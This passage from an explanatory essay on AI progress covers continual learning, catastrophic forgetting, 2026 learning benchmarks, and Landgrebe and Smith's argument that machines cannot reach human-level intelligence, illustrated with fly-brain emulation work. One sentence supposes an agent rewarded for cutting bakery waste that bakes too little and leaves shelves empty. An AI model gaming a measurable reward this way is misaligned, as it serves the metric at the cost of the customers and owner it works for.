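$$\frac{70\times 10^{9}\times 16}{15\times 10^{12}} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits per token of training text}$$

For each token in its window, by contrast, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, which is some 35 million times as much.

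This makes the window accurate, but it takes a lot of memory. If the bakery's conversations and emails come to 20,000 words a day, a year of 300 working days produces about 8 million tokens, which would need about 2.5 terabytes of fast memory at Llama 3's rate. Engineers can reduce that figure, but the memory needed still grows with every token the system keeps. The window's contents also normally disappear at the end of the session. Patel found that a model began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but that it lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended.

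The software can instead condense a session into a summary, or save notes and fetch them later. Notes require few resources, last as long as the file does, and can be read and corrected by the owner. They can also contain procedures, such as a script for checking the supplier's delivery times. But when the agent writes a note, it has to judge what will matter later. According to Patel, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. The agent also has to find the note at the right moment. It may miss a note filed under "flour" when a customer wants a wedding cake for the Wednesday after Easter.

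### Training the model again

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on new examples so that what it learns is stored in its weights. The model can then use it in every later session without looking anything up. Khurram Javed, a former student of the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, gives the example of the programming tool Cursor in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). As he understands it, the company behind Cursor collects data from many users and updates its autocomplete model on the whole batch.

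That works for lessons that many users share, but the bakery's owner wants her copy to learn about her own supplier. As Javed points out, a customer like her does not want to compete with 100,000 others over what the model learns. A developer could leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones for each customer, but one bakery doesn't provide many examples to train on.

The remaining option is to change the weights continually while the system is working. One technique, *test-time training*, adjusts them using the input the model is processing. It contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the changes afterwards. Javed says that anyone can already update a model on each new example, but doing so damages what it learned earlier.

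### Catastrophic forgetting

A network with two weights is enough to show how the damage happens. It predicts how many loaves the bakery will sell:

$$\text{loaves} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The input $x_1$ is 1 every day, and $x_2$ is 1 on Saturdays and 0 otherwise. Training has set $w_1$ to 100 and $w_2$ to 50, so the network correctly predicts 100 loaves on a weekday and 150 on a Saturday. Then a rival bakery stops opening on Saturdays, and sales that day rise to 210. The prediction was 60 too low. The usual training rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input, multiplied by a step size $\eta$:

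$$\Delta w_i = \eta \times \text{error} \times x_i$$

With a step size of 0.5, both weights go up by 30, to 130 and 80. The network now predicts Saturday's sales correctly, at 210 loaves. But the same update makes it predict 130 loaves for a weekday such as Tuesday, when the bakery will still sell 100.

An LLM has billions of weights or more, and each one contributes to many abilities, so training it on one subject can damage its abilities in others that seem unrelated. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the discovery of this problem to 1989, when researchers found that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier. They called this catastrophic interference, but it is now usually called *catastrophic forgetting*.

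Researchers have several partial remedies. *Replay* mixes old examples with new ones. If the bakery's network keeps training on weekday examples along with the new Saturday ones, its weights settle at 100 and 110, which are right for both. For an LLM, replay would require keeping a suitable sample of the old training data and paying to train on it again. A second approach discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and a third adds new units to the network for new tasks.

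Sutton, who calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", wants to give every weight its own step size and have the system learn them. Suppose the bakery's network uses a step size of 0.02 for $w_1$ and 0.98 for $w_2$. Training on the same busy Saturday then raises $w_1$ by 1.2 and $w_2$ by 58.8. The Saturday prediction is again 210, but the weekday prediction rises only to 101.2.

In this example it is obvious which weight belongs to Saturdays, but a large network would have to learn this. Sutton also wants to keep adding units with random weights, because a network loses its initial random variety as it trains. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these ideas. Javed says that their methods would not work on an existing LLM, because a model would have to learn its step sizes from the beginning along with everything else. Sutton hopes to have much better methods within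 a couple of years, so "curable" is still partly a forecast, and his company depends on it.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton criticizes LLMs for lacking a goal as well as for having fixed weights. He helped to found *reinforcement learning*, the study of learning by trial and error from a reward. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that LLMs learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen next. To learn from ordinary life, a system needs some way to tell whether things went well, as a chess program can by winning or losing. Sutton argues that an LLM in conversation has no goal and therefore no right or wrong thing to say. If a user reacts unexpectedly, the LLM isn't surprised in any way that changes it.

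He also appeals to what he and Javed call the *big world hypothesis*: the world is far more complex than any agent, so nobody could teach the agent everything in advance. People become useful in a job by learning the peculiarities of their own small part of the world, such as what a particular client likes.

Patel answered that models do change course within a session, for example by dropping a failing approach to a maths problem and trying another. He also thinks imitating people gives a model a good starting point for trial and error, because it will then get some answers right and can build on those. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token.

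They disagreed about children too. Sutton said that infants learn by waving their hands and moving their eyes, and that nobody shows them which muscles to use. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but regards culture as a thin layer over the learning people share with other animals, and he thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

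Karpathy doubts that animals are the right model. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Evolution built in a great deal, and Karpathy sees training on internet text as a crude but workable substitute for it. Patel later conceded to Sutton that evolution supplies a way of learning more than knowledge.

Sutton is largely right about a chatbot in use, but his criticism applies less well to how developers now train LLMs, which includes trial and error on problems with checkable answers. He replies that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of each step are already known, whereas people have to discover how the physical world behaves. Software falls somewhere in between. An agent often can't predict what a program will do, but it can run the program and learn from the result.

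### The era of experience

In April 2025, a few months before that interview, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that experience would soon replace human data as the main source of progress in AI. David Silver had led the work on AlphaGo. He and Sutton expect agents to learn over years instead of in short conversations, to act through sensors and software as well as dialogue, to get their rewards from results, and to plan in ways that need not resemble human thought.

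Their example of an early success is AlphaProof, which performed at medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a system that checks proofs. So the program began with human knowledge, as Patel would recommend, but most of its practice came from its own attempts.

Silver and Sutton think that human judgement limits what a system can learn. If an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, the system can't discover a better recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. It could discover that recipe if people ate the cake and reported how it tasted. But a result that is easy to measure may not be the one that people want. An agent rewarded for reducing a bakery's waste could bake too little and leave the shelves empty. Silver and Sutton propose letting users say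 how satisfied they are and adjusting the reward accordingly, but this helps only if users notice the problem.

They also say that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a strong enough foundation. This is a prediction, and they acknowledge that earlier agents that mastered games did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. They agree with Dreyfus that experience is important but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about machines.

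Their proposal also responds to the objection that most human skills leave no usable training data. Psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, because patients expect privacy. Business negotiations happen in private, and a factory may have a machine that nobody has filmed or written about. A system that learns only from records will struggle in all these cases, but one that learns on the job could produce its own data, as people do.

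A machine might need far more practice than a person does. If it needs a thousand times as much, it would take 500 years to learn what a new baker learns in six months. A thousand copies working in different bakeries could gather that much experience in six months, if the lesson is the same everywhere. They could learn how dough behaves in hot weather this way, but not the habits of one bakery's supplier. A therapist also can't try a thousand approaches on one grieving patient, and it may take months to tell whether treatment has worked.

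Greenblatt agrees that current systems learn less than people do from each experience. He adds that they are worse at judging whether they have done something well, particularly when they are also being trained to get a good verdict. He thinks both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. If he is right, no new kind of machine is needed, but the differences could still matter for a long time.

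AI companies try to teach models skills in advance by having them practise in simulated web browsers and spreadsheets. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this practice pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not imminent. But learning on the job wouldn't necessarily make the practice pointless. Nurses learn on the ward and still benefit from nursing school. Practice in many different environments might also help a model learn new ones faster, and researchers can test whether it does.

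### What the 2026 tests measured

A strong model may do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them, so *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared each system with itself. In one task, an agent must answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

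They ran each system both with access to its earlier experience and without it, and averaged its results over five runs of each task. The measure of learning is how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without its experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Averaged over six kinds of task, the best gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate system that updates a "playbook" of lessons after every problem, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other.

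Here, at least, keeping the whole history worked better than choosing what to keep. That approach takes more computation as the history grows, and a year at the bakery would produce a very long one. Asawa and colleagues also found that agents often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback showing their answers were wrong. The models they tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest.

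The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to ordinary work. There are 120 of them, from 89 professional roles, and each consists of five assignments, with later ones building on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Its weights stayed fixed, but it could keep notes and skills. The paper concludes that sustained learning is difficult for current systems.

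The scores don't show this as clearly as they seem to, because an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Imagine an agent that learns nothing and has a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reaches. It would complete all five in $0.75^5$, or about 24%, of the tasks, and the share of all assignments it passed would be

$$\frac{0.75 + 0.75^2 + 0.75^3 + 0.75^4 + 0.75^5}{5} \approx 46\%$$

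Both numbers are close to the published ones. The real system may have learned a lot while the assignments got harder, or it may have learned very little. Feedback and a second attempt raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 set-ups, but part of that gain could come from the second attempt alone.

Other new tests separate learning from ability more directly. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents work through five series of 100 tasks, both in sequence and with each task on its own, and compares the results. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines whether experience from earlier machine-learning projects changes how an agent starts a new one, what it explores and how well it does.

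### Learning within one session

Progress has been fastest on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions. The best score was about 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra got that score with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard *harness*, the software that supplies a model's inputs, manages its history and carries out its actions. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

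The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing models from different companies, since the standard harness is the same for all of them. But any working system includes a harness, and customers care about what the whole system can do. The 37-point gap between two harnesses for one model suggests that performance depends heavily on how the software manages the context. Either way, a model does not have to change its weights to work out an unfamiliar game.

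Whether this counts as learning from experience is disputed. Sutton doesn't think LLM assistants learn, because their weights never change. Javed says that more context changes a model's state, but that the model only uses the new state as it was trained to. Yet Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as trial-and-error learning in which the adaptation "may happen by any means", explicitly including adaptation in context. By that definition, an agent that discovers the rules of a game during a session has learned them.

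The two processes may work in similar ways. Karpathy describes research on a network that received points on a straight line and then had to predict more of them. When researchers examined its weights, they found something resembling *gradient descent*, the method that training uses to reduce errors. He thinks ordinary LLMs might do something like this inside their layers, but he says nobody really knows.

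It seems reasonable to call this learning, since the agent plays better because of what happened to it. A person with severe amnesia can also learn the rules of a card game in an afternoon, but neither the person nor the agent can build on that learning the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues' score of zero for memory storage reflects this limitation, and an agent could score highly on ARC-AGI-3 and still have it.

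Lasting memory may not be enough either. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. They have to replace habits they have relied on all their lives, and a written reminder to look down would not do that. Using a note about late flour deliveries requires much less of an agent than changing how it does nearly everything.

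### A year on the job

Patel's standard is that after six months, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. To test this kind of learning at the bakery, researchers could hire a person on the day the agent starts, give both the same instructions and corrections, and count how many corrections each needs before a mistake stops. If the agent needs many more corrections than the person, it has not learned the job as a person does.

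Every month, the researchers could give new problems to the experienced agent, a fresh copy with no history, and a fresh copy with only the experienced agent's notes. If the copy with the notes does as well as the experienced agent, everything useful was in the notes. The saxophone comparison would then not hold for this job, and the owner could open a second shop with an experienced agent on its first day. If the experienced agent does better than the copy with the notes, its weights must have picked up something missing from the notes.

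The test should also cover what the owner never mentions. A good assistant might notice that the early customers on Thursdays are nurses coming off a night shift who want something hot. In July the researchers could change the flour supplier to see how long the assistant keeps giving its old advice. In December they could repeat January's tasks to check whether it has forgotten anything.

A new version of the model will probably come out during the year, and it might do better without having learned anything at the bakery, so the fresh copies should come from the same version as the experienced agent. If the owner upgraded, she could give the notes to the new model straight away, but it wouldn't have anything the old one had learned only in its weights unless somebody found a way to transfer it.

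## Whether a mind is too complex to reproduce on a computer

A bakery assistant that learned on the job could probably cope with a new flour supplier, since bakeries have changed suppliers many times before. But human life also produces situations with no close precedent. The mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will ever handle these as people do, because mathematics cannot capture the kind of system a human being is. They made the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that came out in 2022 and in a second edition in 2025, and they answered their critics in a paper of October 2026. The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

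1. Computers can only run mathematical models.
2. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system.
4. A machine can have human-level intelligence only by running an adequate model of the system that produces it in people.
5. So no machine will have human-level intelligence.

Faster computers would not help, because a model of the mind has to exist before a computer can run it. Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists and do not think that the mind is something non-physical.

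Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A mechanical watch is a logic system, however many parts it has. A family dinner is a complex system because a single remark changes what everyone else wants to talk about, an old quarrel affects who answers, and somebody may raise a subject that nobody had thought of. They list several marks of a complex system: it evolves, its parts influence one another's interactions, several forces act on it at once, energy keeps flowing through it, its behaviour depends on context, and it has no fixed set of possible states.

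The book also describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to build reliable technology. Rapaport objects that this makes them impossible to model almost by definition. The argument would then have to show that human intelligence comes from such a system, which is the point in dispute. He adds that the book cites a textbook on complex systems that takes the opposite view and calls them "algorithmic".

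### A gamble with two averages

The most precise part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. Suppose one person throws a die 6,000 times, and 6,000 other people throw a die once each. Both sets of throws will average about 3.5. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history matches the average over all possible histories:

$$\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n}{n} \;\to\; E[X] \quad\text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

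Here $X_1$ is the result at the first step, $X_2$ the result at the second, and $E[X]$ the average over all possible histories. If the two sides differ, one history can be a poor guide to the others.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. A player starts with £100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% a round:

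$$\tfrac12 \times 1.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 1.05$$

But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, so her wealth changes each round by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

The typical player loses about 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The mean is £110.25, but three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the mean is about £13,150, but the typical player has about 52p and only about 14% of players are ahead. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the mean.

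A small program can play this gamble well if it may choose its stake. Suppose it bets a fraction $f$ of its wealth each round and keeps the rest. Heads then multiplies its total wealth by $1 + 0.5f$, and tails by $1 - 0.4f$, so the typical growth factor is

$$\sqrt{(1+0.5f)(1-0.4f)} = \sqrt{1 + 0.1f - 0.2f^2}$$

This is largest when $f$ is a quarter. The factor is then $\sqrt{1.0125} \approx 1.006$, so the money typically grows by about 0.6% a round. After 100 rounds, £100 typically becomes about £186. The program achieves this growth even though it cannot predict any of the tosses.

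*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that when wealth multiplies as it does in this gamble, the rate of change of its logarithm is ergodic. Each round adds either 0.405 or −0.511 to the logarithm of the player's wealth, and the average change per round is about −0.053, whether taken over time for one player or across many players. The gamble is therefore non-ergodic in wealth but ergodic in the rate of change of its logarithm. Landgrebe and Smith account for this by defining a process as non-ergodic only with respect to a particular quantity.

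People seem to adjust to such gambles too. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) compared people's choices when gains and losses were added to their wealth with their choices when gains and losses multiplied it. They were more cautious in the multiplying version, close to the level of caution that maximises long-run growth. Here a simple formula describes both the non-ergodic process and, roughly, how people respond to it.

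Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. This is fair, because the coin never changes and the program is given the odds. But their caveat also implies that non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a process beyond mathematics, so the argument has to rest on the claim that human life is irregular in some deeper way.

### What past data can guarantee

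Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to machine learning by comparing the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the examples a developer has, with the *true risk*. For a spam filter $f$, the true risk is the expected loss on an email drawn at random from the whole distribution $\mathcal D$ that the emails come from:

$$R(f) = E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an email, $y$ is the correct folder, and $\ell$ is the loss. Developers cannot calculate the true risk, so they estimate it with the empirical risk, ideally on emails the filter has not trained on. Distribution shift can make that estimate inaccurate. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future distribution will always differ from the past one and a good test result cannot guarantee good performance later.

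This confuses being non-ergodic with being hard to learn. Suppose a box contains one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws one at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, because any single history averages 90% or 10% heads, while the average over all histories is 50%. But it is easy to learn. If the first five tosses give four heads and a tail, the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin favours heads. A program that uses the earlier tosses will soon predict correctly about 90% of the time.

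According to the book, complex systems are also *non-Markovian*, meaning that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A program that used only the latest sentence of a conversation would therefore fail. But an LLM can also use a remark from the beginning of a long conversation, as long as the remark is still in the context window.

A change in the distribution does not have to be disastrous either. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the old and new distributions never differ by more than $\delta$ in the probability they give to any event. Then

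$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le R_{\text{old}}(f) + \delta$$

If $\delta$ were 0.05, a filter that gets 2% of the old emails wrong would get at most 7% of the new ones wrong. Nobody can measure $\delta$ for future emails, so Landgrebe and Smith are right that past results offer no unconditional guarantee. But people have no such guarantee either. An experienced doctor has learned from past patients, and her next patient may have a disease she has never seen.

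### The case from physics

People who think AGI is possible often argue that neural networks can represent any behaviour. They appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko and other mathematicians proved around 1990. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error $\varepsilon$, however small. The theorem says that some neural network $g$ with a single layer of hidden units satisfies

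$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ in the range}$$

Units that each add one bend to a line illustrate why. Ten of them can approximate the curve $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025, using ten straight pieces. More units can follow more complicated curves. So if intelligent behaviour amounts to a function from what someone perceives to what they do, a large enough network could in principle compute it.

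Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but point out its limits. Their most serious point is that it shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training would ever find it. Only experience can show how far training gets. They also say that the theorem covers a fixed range of inputs, whereas the world is open-ended. This matters less for a text-based system, because its limited context window allows only a finite, if enormous, number of different inputs.

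Finally, Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem assumes a stable function, while people change. A man may answer "How's your brother?" cheerfully on Monday and angrily on Friday. But if the input includes what happened between the brothers on Wednesday, both answers could come from one stable function. They could correctly reply that nobody can record everything that affects a person, but people who know the man also work with an incomplete record.

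A more ambitious argument starts from physics. The original *Church-Turing thesis* is that a simple kind of computer could calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure with unlimited time and paper. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much broader principle, now usually called the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. The argument is that a brain is a finite physical system, so if Deutsch is right, a computer can simulate it.

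In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes according to

$$\psi(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}\,\psi(0)$$

Here $\psi(0)$ is the state of the system at the start, $\psi(t)$ is its state at time $t$, $H$ describes its energy, including how its parts interact, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. Given $H$ and the starting state, the equation determines the system's state at any later time.

Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. The first is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and that physics has good models mainly of artificial or idealised settings. This is correct, but it only removes a proof that simulation is possible. To show that simulation is impossible, they would need evidence that something in the brain does what no computer can. According to *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, their book points out that there are infinitely more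 functions than programs to compute them. Most functions are therefore uncomputable, but this does not show that a brain computes one of them.

Their strongest reply is that nobody could get the information a simulation would need. They estimate that a brain contains roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, and it also keeps exchanging energy and information with its surroundings. Fully describing even 300 particles with two possible states each can take $2^{300}$ numbers, or about $10^{90}$. Measuring the quantum state of a living brain is hopeless. This rules out copying a brain particle by particle, but few supporters of brain emulation propose that.

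Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a brain can't predict one either. If a simulation of an engineer's brain could talk to colleagues and design a bridge as well as the engineer does, it would be a human-level AI even if it couldn't forecast an election.

### Copying a fly

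The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it "before long", and that AI will follow. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, sides with Landgrebe and Smith against him. Fjelland reports their reply that scientists cannot model even the simplest living things, such as the single-celled archaea, because more than 100,000 biological molecules interact in each one. This leaves open whether a useful copy of a brain has to include that much molecular detail.

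*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an *emulation* does so by reproducing the original's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. An LLM trained on a woman's diary might simulate her style well, but if somebody asked it about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would contain the memory or report that it had none.

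Emulation usually starts from a *connectome*, a map of which nerve cells connect to which. To make one, researchers slice a dead brain into extremely thin sections, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each cell from one slice to the next. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and researchers have had its connectome for decades. Yet in 2023 the Astral Codex Ten review still cited it as an animal whose behaviour nobody could model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models reproduce some specific behaviours of the worm.

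The fruit fly has become the main test case. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a connectome of more than 125,000 nerve cells into a working model. They treated each cell as a very simple unit whose voltage $V$ follows a rule of this kind:

$$\tau\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I$$

The voltage leaks back towards its resting level $V_{\text{rest}}$ at a speed set by $\tau$, while input $I$ from other cells pushes it up or down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires and affects the cells it connects to. According to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, every cell had the same settings, and the team adjusted only one constant, the overall strength of the connections, by trial and error. The model still correctly predicted which cells respond to sugar and which ones the fly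 needs to extend its feeding tube.

Public claims then went further than the evidence. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body and planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million nerve cells, within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model came from the 2024 work and that Eon had not released the new link to the body. In September, Google Research described a new connectome of a male fly, with more than 166,000 nerve cells, which includes the nerve cord that controls the body. People online soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensing to acting. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and hardly used its eyes.

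In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading such demonstrations can be. They connected a model of the worm's 302 nerve cells to a simulated fly's body. They linked the body's 148 sensors at random to the worm's sensory cells, and trained a separate neural network to imitate real flies by turning the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues point out that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning happened in the separate network.

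Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (October 2026) avoid this problem by training nothing. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, they built a network of 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, keeping the settings of the 2024 model. Two fixed rules linked it to a simulated body. One turned smells and approaching objects into signals from sensory cells, and the other turned motor signals into steps. They let 20 virtual flies search for 32 sources of smell in nine arenas with walls in the way.

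| Version of the fly | Share of smell sources reached |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 95% |
| Same number of connections for each cell, but with different partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about smells) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Original leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The wiring and the feedback from the senses evidently both mattered. The simulated fly could also learn. It began to avoid a smell it had previously approached when Minnick and colleagues weakened certain connections, as dopamine does in a real fly.

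Minnick and colleagues tested 15 of the model's pathways whose function biologists already know, and only seven behaved as they should. The nerve cell that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate its muscle, because in a real fly part of the link is a direct electrical connection that the connectome omits. A single smell activated 68% of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the team greatly weakened one type of connection. Stimulating the steering cell on one side turned the simulated fly the wrong way.

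This evidence counts against the strongest version of Landgrebe and Smith's claim. A fly is a complex system by their standards, and a crude model that omits nearly all of its molecules can find its way to a smell for some of the same reasons a fly does. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, and this one covers only a little of what a fly does. According to The Transmitter, most published models of this type have predicted simple functions that scientists already understood.

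A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly half a million times as many as the model fly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping at about $100 per nerve cell in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from an estimated $16,500 per cell for the first worm connectome. At $100 per cell, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian cells are larger and harder to trace.

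A map alone would not be enough. No one has recorded every firing of nearly all the nerve cells in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still do not know which biological details an emulation needs. Chalmers's "before long" therefore looks optimistic for human brains, unless AI greatly speeds up the work. But these gaps give little reason to think emulation is impossible.

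### What a proof would need

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics" and compare their result to Turing's proof about the halting problem. That proof shows what such a claim requires. Suppose a program $H$ could always tell whether any program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program $D$ that takes another program as input, uses $H$ to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When given its own text, $D$ stops exactly when $H$ outputs that it won't. $H$ is therefore wrong about $D$, so $H$ cannot exist, whatever anyone invents in future.

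Rapaport points out that the argument about complex systems contains no step like this. He separates an "epistemic cannot", meaning that no known method can model complex systems, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no method ever could. The evidence in the book mostly supports the weaker claim. To support the stronger one, the book says that the necessary mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and it cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

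Rapaport's reply shows that the proof is incomplete, but the mere possibility of new mathematics is no reason to expect any. If AGI needed a perfect model of a brain, scepticism would be reasonable even without a proof. So his other objection, that AGI does not need a perfect model, matters more.

Every useful model leaves things out. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the air in the balloon, but a description of every atom would only get in the way, a point Rapaport borrows from the physicist Frank Wilczek. The same applies to minds, since a cook who tried to take account of everything in the kitchen would never finish making dinner. Rapaport suggests that partial models may even be necessary for intelligence, because a person or machine has to ignore most of the world to act in time.

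The book answers that even an approximation of a complex system will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error of one part in a thousand would then grow about a thousandfold in 20 days and swamp the forecast, so nobody can predict whether it will rain in Bergen on a particular afternoon next spring. But the computer model behind the forecast can keep producing realistic weather for years, with about the right amount of rain in each season.

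Copying a mind could work in the same way. A slightly inaccurate emulation of a teacher would soon say different things from the teacher, as an identical twin would. But it could still teach well, which is all AGI requires. The growing errors would matter if they also made the emulation incoherent. That is possible, but exponential growth alone does not show that it would happen.

### Responding to the unexpected

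Landgrebe and Smith write at the end of their paper that nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that the human brain can respond to them adequately, an ability they call intelligence. This claim creates a problem for the rest of the paper, because a brain is finite and has lived through only one short history. If it can still respond adequately to an unpredictable world, then doing so does not require an adequate model of that world.

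Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a brain copes without running a model, whereas a computer can only run models and so would need a model of the brain. This answer works only if a computer must copy a brain to get the ability. The program that bets a quarter of its wealth handles a simple non-ergodic process without copying anyone's brain. The book's definition of AGI does not require a copy either. According to Astral Codex Ten, it includes any AI that deals with the problems in people's surroundings about as adequately as people do.

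A hotel receptionist who has never dealt with a flood discovers on a Sunday night that a burst pipe has flooded forty rooms. No statistician could give her the probability distribution for such nights. She turns off the water, moves an elderly couple first, and rings the hotel across the road, which is usually half empty on Sundays. The situation is new, but most of its parts are familiar. She knows that water runs downhill, tired guests want a dry bed, and other hotels have spare rooms. A machine that had learned these regularities could combine them too, even if it had learned them in a different way.

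Some situations are new in a deeper way because familiar things stop behaving as usual. In early 2020, shaking hands became risky and avoiding restaurants became a sensible precaution. People responded to the pandemic in very different ways, and few would call all of those responses adequate. Human-level performance here means doing about as well as people do, which often involves making mistakes at first and then correcting them. A machine with frozen weights and poor notes would be at a disadvantage in a crisis that lasted two years.

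Landgrebe and Smith do make the testable prediction that machines will not cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens can contain fewer than $10^{14}$ of them. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but people also type sensible requests that nobody has written before, and LLMs answer many of them well. The prediction must therefore concern some deeper kind of novelty, but Landgrebe and Smith do not say how to recognise it before a machine has failed.

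They also ask whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable as the world keeps changing, and say they are confident that the answer is no. If they had proved it impossible, that question would already be settled. They dispute the evidence from existing benchmarks and propose tests with constantly renewed data that developers cannot train on in advance, which is a good idea even if their argument is wrong. To test for human-level ability, researchers would have to give people the same problems, because failing to handle an event that nobody could have handled well does not show that a machine is below human level.

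## Whether learning human behaviour from data is computationally intractable

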